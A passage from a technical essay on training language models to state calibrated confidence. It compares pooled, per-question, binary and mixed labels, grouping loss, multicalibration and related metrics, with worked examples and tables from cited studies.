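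The cost rises with the number of bins because each bin has to learn its accuracy from its own answers. Fitting a smooth curve to all the answers avoids this. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, compare how the number of samples grows with the number of bins B and the target error ε:

- histogram binning: in proportion to B/ε²
- fitting a curve with a few parameters: in proportion to 1/ε²
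- fitting a curve and then binning its values: in proportion to 1/ε² + B, apart from logarithmic factors

The last method, which the paper introduces, labels each bin with the average of the curve's values instead of the average grade. This average is much less noisy because the curve's values within a bin lie close together, while the grades are all 0 or 1. With 100 bins, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on one set of images and one fifth as large on another. The theory requires a curve that can fit the true relation between score and accuracy, and the experiments used image classifiers, not language models.

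*Combining Priors with Experience* makes a similar argument for a curve with three parameters, which needs only three bins' worth of answers. At the standard above, that is 1,800 answers, however many bins there are. The proof assumes that scores follow a beta distribution for right answers and another for wrong answers.

Bins that are too wide hide differences between their members, just as a task category does. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any set of bins, the calibration error measured after binning can be zero when the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

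A simple case shows how to balance the two errors. Suppose that N scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each score equals the true chance of being correct. With B bins of equal width, the mean squared error of the labels is about

1/(12B²) + B/(6N)

The first term is the variation hidden inside the bins, and the second is the sampling noise. Their sum is lowest when B is the cube root of N, so 1,000 answers support 10 bins and 8,000 support 20. Real scores are less evenly spread and less accurate, but a few bins are often a sensible choice because the best number of bins grows slowly with the number of answers.

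The answers also need to be spread so that no bin has too few. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves a guarantee for any fixed set of groups, but the guarantee becomes weak if a poor choice of groups leaves one with few members. Language models mostly state high confidence, so bins of equal width would leave the low-confidence bins almost empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this problem.

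Earlier guarantees for histogram binning required the trainer to choose the bins on one part of the data and measure their accuracy on another. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that the same data can serve both purposes. They found that splitting worsened results by a practically significant amount on a set of credit default records.

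### More questions or more samples per question

Suppose that a trainer can afford N answers and divides them among n questions with k samples each, so N = nk. If the questions are a random selection from a large group, the variance of the estimated group accuracy is

(V + E[p(1 − p)]/k) / n = (kV + E[p(1 − p)]) / N

For a fixed total number of answers, the standard error of a pooled label is lowest at k = 1, when each answer is to a different question. A new question is always at least as useful for a pooled label as another sample of an old one. In the invented category, 100 answers to 100 different questions give a standard error of 4.8 points. Ten answers to each of ten questions give 10.2 points, and 100 answers to one question give 30 points, because that question may not be typical of the category.

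The same reasoning applies to training with a proper scoring rule. The model learns the average label of the questions it can't tell apart, and V in the formula becomes the variance of p among those questions. Training on 10,000 questions sampled once works as well as training on 1,000 questions sampled ten times if those questions all have the same p, and better if p varies. ConfTuner, for example, trains on one response to each of 2,000 questions.

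Researchers have studied the same choice for human annotators, who are cheap but make mistakes. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) estimates each worker's reliability by comparing the worker's labels with the model's current predictions. In its theory, labeling each example once is better if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

In experiments by Khetan and colleagues, one label per example was best even with much less reliable workers. They fixed the budget at 1.2 million simulated labels for one set of images and 35,000 human labels for another, and accuracy was highest in both when they spread the labels over as many images as possible. But a standard method that couldn't learn from the model's predictions improved when they went from one to five labels per image, because it needed repeated labels to identify reliable workers.

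The comparison with confidence labels is imperfect. Annotators try to report a fixed truth, so a majority vote can remove their errors. With sampled answers, the model should learn the variation, and a majority vote would turn a 70% chance of being correct into a label of 100%. Covering more examples is still an advantage for confidence labels.

This advantage depends on conditions that often fail in practice:

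- The trainer may run out of questions with reference answers. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training questions, and after using each once, a trainer can only sample them again. As Khetan and colleagues summarize earlier work, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis showed in 2008 that the value of repeated labels depends on the cost of a new example relative to the cost of a label.
- A model that memorizes its labels copies the error of each one instead of averaging it away, and only more samples per question (or shrinkage) can reduce that error.
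- Text training needs averaged labels to teach intermediate confidence values, even if the averaging leaves fewer questions.
- A trainer who wants to balance the training set across confidence levels needs labels with more than two values.

A direct test would hold the number of answers fixed and vary only how the trainer divides them among questions. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) sets up such a test for human labels, using 12,000 annotations to label either 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) divides the annotations unevenly, with one label for most examples and many labels for some. This uneven split would suit confidence labels, since a trainer needs repeated samples of only some questions to estimate k*.

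### The cost in GPU-hours

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 36,915 questions, or about 1.85 million in total, which took about 147 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. Sampling ten responses per question took about 32 GPU-hours, more than three times the 8.8 GPU-hours needed for 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning for the same number of steps took about 127 GPU-hours because it generates new responses at every step. Several training runs can use the same sampled responses, so the sampling only has to be done once.

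Wang and colleagues balanced the confidence levels by keeping only as many responses at each level as the rarest level had. This left 34,900 training examples, or 2% of the responses, from 11,539 questions.

They also trained a model on labels from ten samples. On the mathematics test sets, it had an AUROC of 79.7 and a Brier score of 17.7 on a scale of 100, against 79.9 and 17.3 for the model with labels from 50 samples. The difference is small, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of samples, because the training sets also differed in size and composition. The ten-sample set had 5,400 responses and left out every question that the model always or never solved.

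For questions that the model always or never solves, most of the 50 samples are unnecessary because the first few already give the same label. A trainer could draw five answers to every question and continue to 50 only if their grades differ. Since the model's answers are all right or all wrong on 61% of the questions, this would need fewer than half the samples.

Stopping early in this way biases the labels. If the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance that its first five answers are all correct, which would fix the label at 100%. Over many such questions, the labels would average about 86% instead of 80%. Treating each graded answer as a separate training example, as Kadavath and colleagues did with their 30 copies of each question, removes this bias among questions with the same success rate. Questions with mixed grades then count up to ten times as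 much as the others, so the trainer would have to reweight them if the model can't tell apart questions with different success rates.

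## Has a model trained on pooled labels learned more than question difficulty?

Pooled labels are easy to produce, but a model that fits them perfectly states a confidence that reflects only how hard each kind of question is. This difficulty-level confidence is the same for every question of a kind. Item-level confidence would also vary between questions of the same kind, or between answers to the same question, according to each answer's chance of being correct.

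### The loss for pooled labels

Suppose every question in a category is labeled with the category's accuracy, m. If the model states a confidence c for one of these questions, the squared-error loss is (c − m)², which is lowest at c = m regardless of the probability p that the model answers that question correctly. With binary labels for the same answers, the expected loss would be lowest at c = p. Training on label text also leads the model to state m, because every example in the category has the same target string.

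In the invented multiplication category, the label is 35%. A model that states the true 95% for "10 x 10" has a loss of 0.60² = 0.36, and stating the true 20% for "47 x 83" gives a loss of 0.15² = 0.0225. Over the whole category the average is

0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.0225 = 0.09

A model that always states 35% has a training loss of zero, while a model that states each question's exact accuracy has a loss of 0.09, the between-question variance. On the actual outcomes, the model that always states 35% has a Brier score that is worse by the same 0.09 (0.2275 against 0.1375).

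This argument assumes the model can identify each question's category. If it can't, the loss is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals the average label of all the questions it fails to distinguish.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A standard way to split the Brier score shows what the model that always states 35% is missing. Sort the answers by stated confidence, and let n_b be the number of answers with confidence c_b, a_b their accuracy, N the total number of answers and ā the overall accuracy. Then

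Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability: Σ (n_b / N) × (c_b − a_b)²
- resolution: Σ (n_b / N) × (a_b − ā)²
- uncertainty: ā(1 − ā)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is high if answers with different stated confidence also differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the answers, so changing the stated confidence can't affect it.

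In the multiplication category, uncertainty is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so their reliability is zero. Resolution is zero for the model that always states 35% and 0.09 for the model that states the true probabilities. ECE measures the same gaps as reliability, without squaring them, so it can't distinguish the two models. AUROC can distinguish them, because it is 0.5 for the first model and 0.76 for the second, but only if the test contains a single category.

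### Why a mixed test set hides the problem

Most test sets mix easy and hard kinds of question. Suppose half of the test questions are multiplications from the invented category and half are additions, and the model answers 90% of the additions correctly. Of every 15 additions, 14 are easy (p = 0.95) and one is hard (p = 0.20). A model that has learned only the category labels states 35% confidence for every multiplication and 90% for every addition.

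Additions make up 72% of the right answers, and multiplications make up 87% of the wrong ones. The probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one is therefore 0.72 × 0.87 ≈ 0.62. The two tie in another 34% of pairs, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.79. That is higher than Uncertainty Distillation achieved in any of Hager and colleagues' four tests with Llama and Ministral. But within either category, the model's AUROC is 0.5.

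The overall figure is a weighted average, as Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.34, and the AUROC is 0.5 within categories and 0.94 between them. If the model learned to separate easy from hard questions in both categories, its AUROC within each would rise from 0.5 to 0.76, but its overall AUROC would rise only from 0.79 to 0.89. The more categories a test contains, the less weight the first term has. With 20 categories of equal size and accuracy, λ is only 0.05.

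Bulut groups attempts by individual problem, and his examples show how well difficulty alone can predict correctness. He took 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote to 91,573 problems and scored each solution by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This score does not depend on the solution itself, and for 92% of the problems it came from a single other attempt. Its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that earlier papers report for probes of a model's internal activations.

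He then rebuilt one such probe, which predicts success from the activations after only four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within them, no better than chance. The within-problem figure comes from the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers, so it covers a narrow set of mathematics questions. The probe learned from individual outcomes rather than pooled labels, so even binary labels don't guarantee item-level confidence.

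### Measuring within groups

The remedy is to compute AUROC only from pairs of answers in the same category. A model that has learned nothing beyond the category labels then scores exactly 0.5. The Brier score allows a similar check. A model that states each category's accuracy scores 0.159 on the mixed test set, so a lower score shows that the model separates answers within at least one category. A higher score is ambiguous, because a model can separate answers well and still score badly if it is poorly calibrated.

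Categories with few wrong answers give noisy results, and those with none can't contribute. The tester also has to decide how much weight to give each category. Bulut's probe, for instance, scored 0.496 when he weighted problems by their number of failures and 0.515 when he weighted them by their number of right–wrong pairs.

A single wrong answer to an easy question lowers the score of a model that correctly rated the question as easy, so even the true probabilities reach only 0.76 in the multiplication category. A tester with several answers per question can avoid this by using the "cross-question C-index" from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). This is the chance that, of two questions with different measured accuracy, the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher average confidence, with ties again counting as half. The paper compares questions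 across a whole dataset, but the same calculation works within a category. In the multiplication category, it gives 0.5 for the model that always states 35% and 1 for the true probabilities, apart from sampling noise in the measured accuracies.

Zhou and colleagues also measure AUROC among answers to the same question. Their example has two questions with ten answers each. All ten answers to the first question have a confidence of 1, and nine are correct. All ten answers to the second have a confidence of 0, and one is correct. The overall AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. In their experiments, which used token probabilities rather than verbalized confidence, all five models separated questions better than they separated answers to the same question.

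### Grouping loss

Within-group AUROC requires the tester to choose the groups, and the ones that matter may not be obvious. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a method that searches for them. They build on an earlier result by Kull and Flach, which splits the Brier score into three losses:

- calibration loss, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the accuracy at that confidence
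- grouping loss, the variance of the true probability among cases with the same stated confidence
- irreducible loss, the randomness that remains even if every true probability is known

Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated, but the group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. In the multiplication category, if the question-level probability is the true one, always stating 35% gives a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.09 and an irreducible loss of 0.1375. Resolution and grouping loss always add up to the between-question variance, so a model with lower resolution has a grouping loss that is higher by the same amount.

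The difficulty is that nobody can observe the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead:

1. Sort the cases into bins by confidence.
2. Within each bin, use half of the data to fit a decision tree, which looks for regions with different accuracy. The tree's input is the network's internal representation of each case.
3. Measure each region's accuracy on the other half of the data, and compute the variance of these accuracies within the bin.
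4. Subtract the variance that comes from sampling noise and from binning.

If the tree separated the multiplications into easy and hard, it would find the full 0.09. If it found only the cluster of 20 easy and 20 hard questions, the two regions would have accuracies of 0.575 and 0.20, and the estimate would be

0.4 × 0.225² + 0.6 × 0.15² ≈ 0.034

A low estimate may therefore mean only that the tree missed the relevant differences. The correction for noise is also essential, because with ten answers per region and an accuracy of 0.35, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.02 even if all the questions were equally hard.

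Perez-Lebel and colleagues found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other unusual renditions, but little or none on ordinary photographs. They also found grouping loss in a language model that matched questions to topics when they tested it on five topics it had not been trained on, but found no evidence of it on the five training topics. Recalibrating the scores didn't remove the loss for either kind of model.

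Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the method to language models' answers. They generated about 10,000 questions for each of three relations in a knowledge base: people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. They measured Mistral-7B's confidence by the consistency of its answers, and for birth dates it was close to calibrated overall. Calibration was satisfactory on questions about Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people, a difference that a test of average calibration would not have shown.

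Their remedy, "reconfidencing", divides the questions into eight groups with a decision tree and fits a separate isotonic map to each group. The table compares this with a single map for all questions, with both measures multiplied by 100. Some of the uncalibrated Brier scores exceed 100, so the paper seems to add the squared errors for "correct" and "incorrect", which would double the usual score.

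| Model and questions | Source of confidence | Brier score: one map | Brier score: map per group | Grouping loss: one map | Grouping loss: map per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, composers | Stated by the model | 34.1 | 26.6 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, composers | Consistency of answers | 33.9 | 27.1 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, founders | Stated by the model | 26.4 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
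| Mistral-7B, birth dates | Stated by the model | 11.1 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain was large for composers and very small for the other two relations. The Brier score is better evidence than the grouping loss, because the same type of tree both chose the groups and estimated the grouping loss. Chen and colleagues also found no advantage on open-ended questions, where there were no well-defined entities to group.

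Unlike pooled labels, reconfidencing keeps the order of the scores within each group, apart from ties.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, as used in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, requires the stated confidence to match the accuracy at each confidence level, both overall and within each of many groups. The groups may overlap, so one question can belong to both "mathematics" and "requires high-school knowledge".

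A model that states each category's label as its confidence already meets this requirement for those categories. It states 35% for the multiplications, and 35% of its answers to them are correct. So a test on the same categories can't show whether the model has learned anything more. The test has to use groups that divide the categories or cut across them. For example, the group "multiplications with a factor that ends in zero" might pick out the easy questions in the invented category, where a confidence of 35% is 60 points too low.

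*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* corrects existing confidence scores. Its basic algorithm rounds the scores to a grid and finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared error, weighted by its share of the data. It then shifts the scores in that combination by the error and repeats the search until all remaining errors are small.

If the multiplications are grouped into easy and hard questions, the first step would raise the stated confidence on easy questions from 35% to 95%, which lowers the Brier score by 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.072. The second step would reduce the confidence on hard questions from 35% to 20%, which lowers the score by another 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.018. Together the two steps recover the whole 0.09.

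Real questions don't come with such groups, so the paper tries two ways of finding them. One clusters the prompts' embeddings. The other asks the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or involves mathematics. The basic algorithm overfits on small groups, so an improved version makes its corrections on larger sets of answers, adjusts scores with a fitted curve instead of a constant shift, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

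The table shows Brier scores with cluster-based groups, averaged over four language models. The starting score is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Test set | Original score | One curve for all answers | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
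| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration. The improved algorithm lowered the Brier score by at most another 0.004, and the basic one did worse than a single curve on all four sets. With groups from the yes-or-no questions, the improved algorithm had the lowest calibration error of the five methods in 10 of 16 MMLU topics. These groups helped correct the level of confidence in particular subjects, but the small gains in Brier score suggest that clustering prompts does little to identify which individual answers are wrong.

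A program can also group answers by both the kind of task and the model's own confidence. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep a record of a model's past answers and their grades. For each new answer, they find the 50 past cases most similar in task and stated confidence, and use the share that were correct. If the model had stated 90% for the easy multiplications and 60% for the hard ones, this would give the two kinds separate values. The full method averages this share with a revised confidence that the model states after reading the record. Its AUROC matched or beat that of self-consistency from ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons.

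### Can a model generalize beyond its labels?

A defender of pooled labels can reply that a network doesn't have to learn the categories. It may instead predict the labels from a feature that varies within categories as well as between them. It could then learn item-level confidence even though the labels contain no item-level information.

Suppose the model's activations contain a signal of doubt that is present for hard questions and absent for easy ones. Take 15 multiplications and 15 additions from the mixed test set. The multiplications include 3 easy questions and 12 hard ones, and the additions include 14 easy questions and one hard one. If the model predicts the label from the signal alone, its best confidence is the average label of the questions with the same signal:

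- easy questions: (3 × 35% + 14 × 90%) / 17 ≈ 80%
- hard questions: (12 × 35% + 1 × 90%) / 13 ≈ 39%

The table compares this model with one that reads off the category and one that states the true probabilities.

| Basis of the confidence | Stated values | Squared error against the labels | Brier score | AUROC within each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 35% and 90% | 0 | 0.159 | 0.50 |
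| Signal of doubt | 80% and 39% | 0.034 | 0.125 | 0.76 |
| True probability | 95% and 20% | 0.063 | 0.096 | 0.76 |

So the reply is right in principle. The model that uses the signal ranks the questions as well as the true probabilities do, although it is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. It could learn to do this only because the categories differ in accuracy. If all the training questions had the same label, no feature would help predict it.

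But a model that relies on recognizing the category fits the labels better, so further training favors it whenever the category is recognizable. In arithmetic, the operator and the number of digits identify the category, which helps explain why Lin and colleagues had to stop training early. GPT-3 did better than a regression on such features, but that doesn't establish whether it learned anything more specific than the category. Generalization is more plausible if the categories are hard to recognize from the question or if training ends before the model has learned them.

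It also requires a signal that indicates correctness across subjects. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) tested what kind of signal models find when the labels are much finer. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The label for each question was the exact probability the model gave to the correct option, which has no sampling noise. They tested the models on topics that were not in the training questions, and read the confidence from an added linear output, not from text.

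The trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics. On scientific and medical questions, however, the predictions correlated more strongly with the consistency of a model's answers than with the accuracy of those answers. On one medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model reliably chooses the same wrong option, and the trained models were strongly overconfident on many such questions.

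In arithmetic, where the test topics were closer to the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues found that models learn to track consistency early in training and that this ability carries over to other datasets. The models learn to track accuracy later, and only for questions similar to those in the training data.

These results make the reply more plausible, because consistency varies between questions in the same category and models learn to use it early, so a model might also learn to use it from pooled labels. But they also limit the reply, because the resulting confidence would separate questions on which the model's answers vary from those on which they don't, and would miss the errors that the model makes every time. Prompted confidence has a similar weakness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment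 More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that models' reported confidence predicted whether they would later stand by an answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly for pooled labels. Lin and colleagues didn't measure AUROC, and the values Han and colleagues report for the same method mix differences between clusters with differences within them. A direct test would vary only how the labels are averaged and measure AUROC within categories at regular intervals during training. If the model trained on pooled labels first learns a general signal of doubt and then learns the categories, its within-category AUROC on new questions should rise at first and later fall back toward 0.5. If it stays high even when the model fits the labels almost perfectly on new questions from the same categories, the few remaining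 differences in confidence must still rank the questions correctly.

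## Should right and wrong answers to the same question get the same label?

Labeling each question separately lets easy and hard questions have different labels, but all answers to the same question still share one. If a model gets "47 x 83" right in 20 of 100 attempts, the 20 right answers and the 80 wrong ones all get a label of 20%. Training on such labels gives the model no reward for lowering its confidence when its reasoning contains a mistake.

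One argument for the shared label, made in *SAGE* (2026), is that a single response can't show whether the model would answer the same way again. A right answer may be lucky, and a binary label would then teach the model to be certain of it. *SAGE*, which trains models to express uncertainty in words, therefore derives its target from a group of responses to the same question.

This is a good reason not to trust a single binary label, but it matters less for a large training set. If the model can't distinguish lucky answers from wrong ones, training with a proper scoring rule averages their binary labels to the right probability. If it can, the shared label hides a difference that the model could have learned.

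### The mixed label

The mixed label of Wang and colleagues is a compromise between the two. Their method, CalibSFT, computes it as

L × s + (1 − L) × y

where s is the share of the k sampled answers that were correct, y is the answer's own grade (1 or 0), and L is a weight between 0 and 1. L = 0 gives the binary label and L = 1 the per-question label. By default, they use L = 0.5 and k = 50.

Both s and y have mean p, the question-level probability, so the mixed label does too. The variance of y is p(1 − p) and that of s is p(1 − p)/k. Their covariance is also p(1 − p)/k, because y is one of the k grades averaged in s. Together these give

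variance = p(1 − p) × [(1 − L)² + (1 − (1 − L)²)/k]

With the default settings, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.75/50 = 0.265, so the variance is about a quarter of a binary label's. The table shows results for other weights. The last two columns use the true success rates of 0.20 for "47 x 83" and 0.95 for "10 x 10".

| L | Variance relative to a binary label (k = 50) | Label for a right answer to "47 x 83" | Label for a wrong answer to "10 x 10" |
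|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

At L = 0.75, the wrong answer to the easy question gets a higher label than the right answer to the hard one. This happens whenever the success rates of two questions differ by more than (1 − L)/L, which is one third at L = 0.75. At L = 0.5 the limit is 1, so no pair can exceed it. Wang and colleagues chose 0.5 partly because it is the largest weight that keeps the label of every right answer above that of every wrong one.

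The lower variance comes at the price of a bias. A mean of p is ideal only if the model can't tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones. Suppose the reasoning contains a clue, and answers with this clue are correct with probability a. Their average label is then

α × a + (1 − α) × p, where α = 1 − L + L/k

With the default settings, α is 0.51, so the label is about halfway between the answer-level and question-level probabilities. If the model answers "47 x 83" correctly 20% of the time overall but 80% of the time when it double-checks, its confidence in the double-checked answers should be 80%. Their average label is 0.51 × 0.80 + 0.49 × 0.20 ≈ 51%.

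This bias can also make the ranking wrong at L = 0.5. Suppose some answers to "10 x 10" contain a visible slip and only 10% of them are correct. Their average label is 0.51 × 0.10 + 0.49 × 0.95 ≈ 52%, slightly higher than the average for the double-checked answers to "47 x 83". The ranking guarantee holds for the labels of individual graded answers, but a model that can't be sure which answers are right learns averages of those labels.

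The best weight depends on how well the model can recognize its own mistakes. Let W be the variance of the answer-level probability among the answers to one question. With many samples per question, the mean squared distance between the mixed label and the answer-level probability is

L² × W + (1 − L)² × (p(1 − p) − W)

This is lowest at L = 1 − W/(p(1 − p)), the share of the variation in correctness that the model can't detect. If the model can detect half of that variation, the best weight is 0.5. But as with shrinkage toward a group's accuracy, training on many examples averages out the noise and leaves the bias, so a large training set favors a smaller L than this formula gives.

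### A controlled comparison

Wang and colleagues tested five values of L on Qwen3-8B. They measured the success rate on each mathematics problem from ten sampled answers, chose 300 problems at each rate from 10% to 90% (2,700 in all), and kept one right and one wrong answer to each. Every version of the model trained on these 5,400 answers for 80 steps of 256 examples, or nearly four passes through the data, with the same loss on the text. Only the labels differed, so this is a much cleaner test of granularity than the earlier comparisons of pooled and binary labels.

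The table gives averages, on a scale of 100, over eight mathematics test sets and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and questions about passages. The last row shows the original model.

| L | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: Brier score | Other questions: AUROC | Other questions: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary) | 68.1 | 32.5 | 59.2 | 38.9 |
| 0.25 | 78.0 | 18.8 | 66.9 | 29.9 |
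| 0.5 | 79.7 | 17.7 | 67.8 | 30.8 |
| 0.75 | 75.9 | 20.0 | 65.8 | 28.4 |
| 1 (per-question) | 73.3 | 19.9 | 57.2 | 35.7 |
| No training | 71.9 | 33.2 | 65.7 | 45.2 |

The mixed labels did better than either extreme on nearly every measure. L = 0.5 had the best results in mathematics and the highest AUROC on the other questions, but L = 0.75 had the best Brier score on those other questions. None of the Brier scores outside mathematics is good, since a model that always states 50% scores 25 on any test set. Outside mathematics, the binary and per-question labels left the model worse at ranking its answers than it had been before training.

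Small differences in the table may be noise. Wang and colleagues report results for the per-question label twice, once as L = 1 and once in a comparison with other methods, where it had an AUROC of 73.5 and a Brier score of 19.2 in mathematics. Its two Brier scores differ by about 0.8, almost as much as the scores for L = 0.25 and L = 0.5 differ from each other. The six-point gap in AUROC between L = 0.5 and L = 1 is much less likely to be noise.

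The choice of training answers can matter as much as the weight. Wang and colleagues' main model also used L = 0.5 and trained for longer on a larger set, but its AUROC outside mathematics was 61.2, compared with 67.8 here.

### The effect of one right and one wrong answer per question

Keeping one right and one wrong answer to every problem simplifies the comparison, but it removes the link between difficulty and correctness. In a natural sample, 90% of the answers to problems with a success rate of 0.9 are right, whereas in this training set half are right at every success rate.

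This puts binary labels at a serious disadvantage. A model normally learns about difficulty from them because easy questions have more labels of 1, but here the labels average 50% for both easy and hard problems. If a model could recognize a problem's difficulty but not whether its answer was right, the best confidence it could learn from these labels would be 50% for every answer. With L = 0.5, it would learn 30% for the hardest problems and 70% for the easiest, and from per-question labels it would learn 10% and 90%. Wang and colleagues' proof that the mixed label has mean p assumes natural proportions, so it doesn't apply to this training set.

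The selection also hurts the per-question label. When answers appear in their natural proportions, right answers tend to have higher labels than wrong ones because more of them come from easy problems. A model could learn from this to state higher confidence when an answer shows signs of being sound. In the balanced set, those signs no longer predict the label, because each problem's right and wrong answers share one. Only the mixed labels still reflect both difficulty and correctness, so the comparison probably overstates their advantage.

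Wang and colleagues also score the labels themselves before any training, as if they were a model's stated confidence. The per-question labels have an AUROC of 50 and a Brier score of 31.67, against 100 and 7.92 for the mixed labels. Much of the per-question label's poor showing follows from the selection. For a problem with success rate s, the squared errors for one right and one wrong answer average

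((1 − s)² + s²)/2

and the mean over the nine success rates is 0.3167. In natural proportions, the squared error would average s(1 − s), or 0.1833 over the same problems, and the AUROC would be about 0.80.

These scores poorly predict how well a label trains a model. Binary labels would have a perfect AUROC and a Brier score of 0, yet they produced the worst model in mathematics. Labels based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 52.1 before training, but produced a model with an AUROC of 74.7. Ratings by a language-model judge started higher, at 75.4, but produced a model with an AUROC of 71.1.

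Weighting the answers in the balanced set would make the average binary label for each problem equal its success rate s again, without new samples. Each right answer would get a weight proportional to s, and each wrong answer a weight proportional to 1 − s.

Another experiment suggests that most of the AUROC comes from recognizing difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their main model on the confidence labels of right answers only. With L = 0.5, all of these labels are at least 50%, and they differ only because success rates differ. The model still reached an AUROC of 77.6 in mathematics, against 79.9 when it also learned from the labels of wrong answers. They drew at least four answers to every test question, so they could have measured AUROC within questions, but they report it only over whole test sets.

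### Mixed labels as text

The proof that mixed labels favor a confidence of p also requires that a proper scoring rule be applied to the label as a number, but the model is trained on the label as text. For "47 x 83", about 80% of the answers have a label near 10%, and the rest have a label near 60%. The mean is 20%, but hardly any labels have that value. If the model can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, it will most likely state a confidence of about 10%.

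With L = 0.5, this pushes the stated confidence toward p/2 when p is below 0.5 and toward (1 + p)/2 when p is above it, an error of up to 25 percentage points. Per-question labels avoid this problem because they scatter around p. The mixed label therefore works best as text when the model can recognize many of its own errors, and it can make confidence too extreme when the model can't.

Training on text works worst with binary labels, because the model learns to write only 0% and 100%. The results at L = 0 fit this explanation. If a model writes only these two values, its Brier score is the percentage of answers it misjudges. A score of 32.5 means that it judges 67.5% of answers correctly, and an AUROC of 68.1 is about what such a model would get.

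So the poor result at L = 0 is evidence against binary labels as text, but not against binary labels in general. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses binary labels in reinforcement learning, with the same squared-error reward as Guo and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, the model had an AUROC of 82.4 and a Brier score of 14.4 on the same mathematics sets, better than any of the five models in the table. This is not a fair comparison of labels either, because reinforcement learning takes far more compute and also changes the model's answers.

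### Balancing the label values

Wang and colleagues trained their main model on equal numbers of answers for each label value and compared it with one trained on the raw mixture. The table shows the results in mathematics.

| Training answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Share of answers given 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced over label values | 14.2 | 17.3 | 79.9 | 14% |
| Raw mixture | 16.4 | 16.6 | 81.7 | 76% |

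Balancing the labels made the stated confidence much more varied, but it improved only the ECE. The model trained on the raw mixture had the better Brier score and AUROC, so there is little reason to balance the labels if training will stop after the supervised stage.

Balancing is meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, but the ablation ends before that stage, so it doesn't test whether balancing helps with it. Cacioli's failed run with a filtered training set suggests that training needs varied labels, but variety alone is not enough. When Cacioli shuffled the labels among the training examples, the AUROC on trivia questions was 0.501, compared with 0.774 when the labels were correctly assigned.

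The full procedure does help reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tried five methods, each starting once from the original model and once from a model trained on balanced mixed labels. Starting from the trained model gave a better average AUROC, Brier score and ECE for all five methods, both in mathematics and on other questions. On individual test sets, it lowered the ECE in 61 of 80 cases. They did not test starting from a model trained on per-question labels, so the benefit could come from supervised training in general rather than from mixing the labels.

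### Mixed labels as rewards

One of the five methods already uses mixed labels in its reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, call it DCPO, for "decoupled calibration policy optimization". At each training step, the model writes eight answers to a question and states its confidence after each one. A program grades the answers and computes the mixed label for each, with L = 0.5. The reward for the confidence statement is

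−|stated confidence − mixed label|

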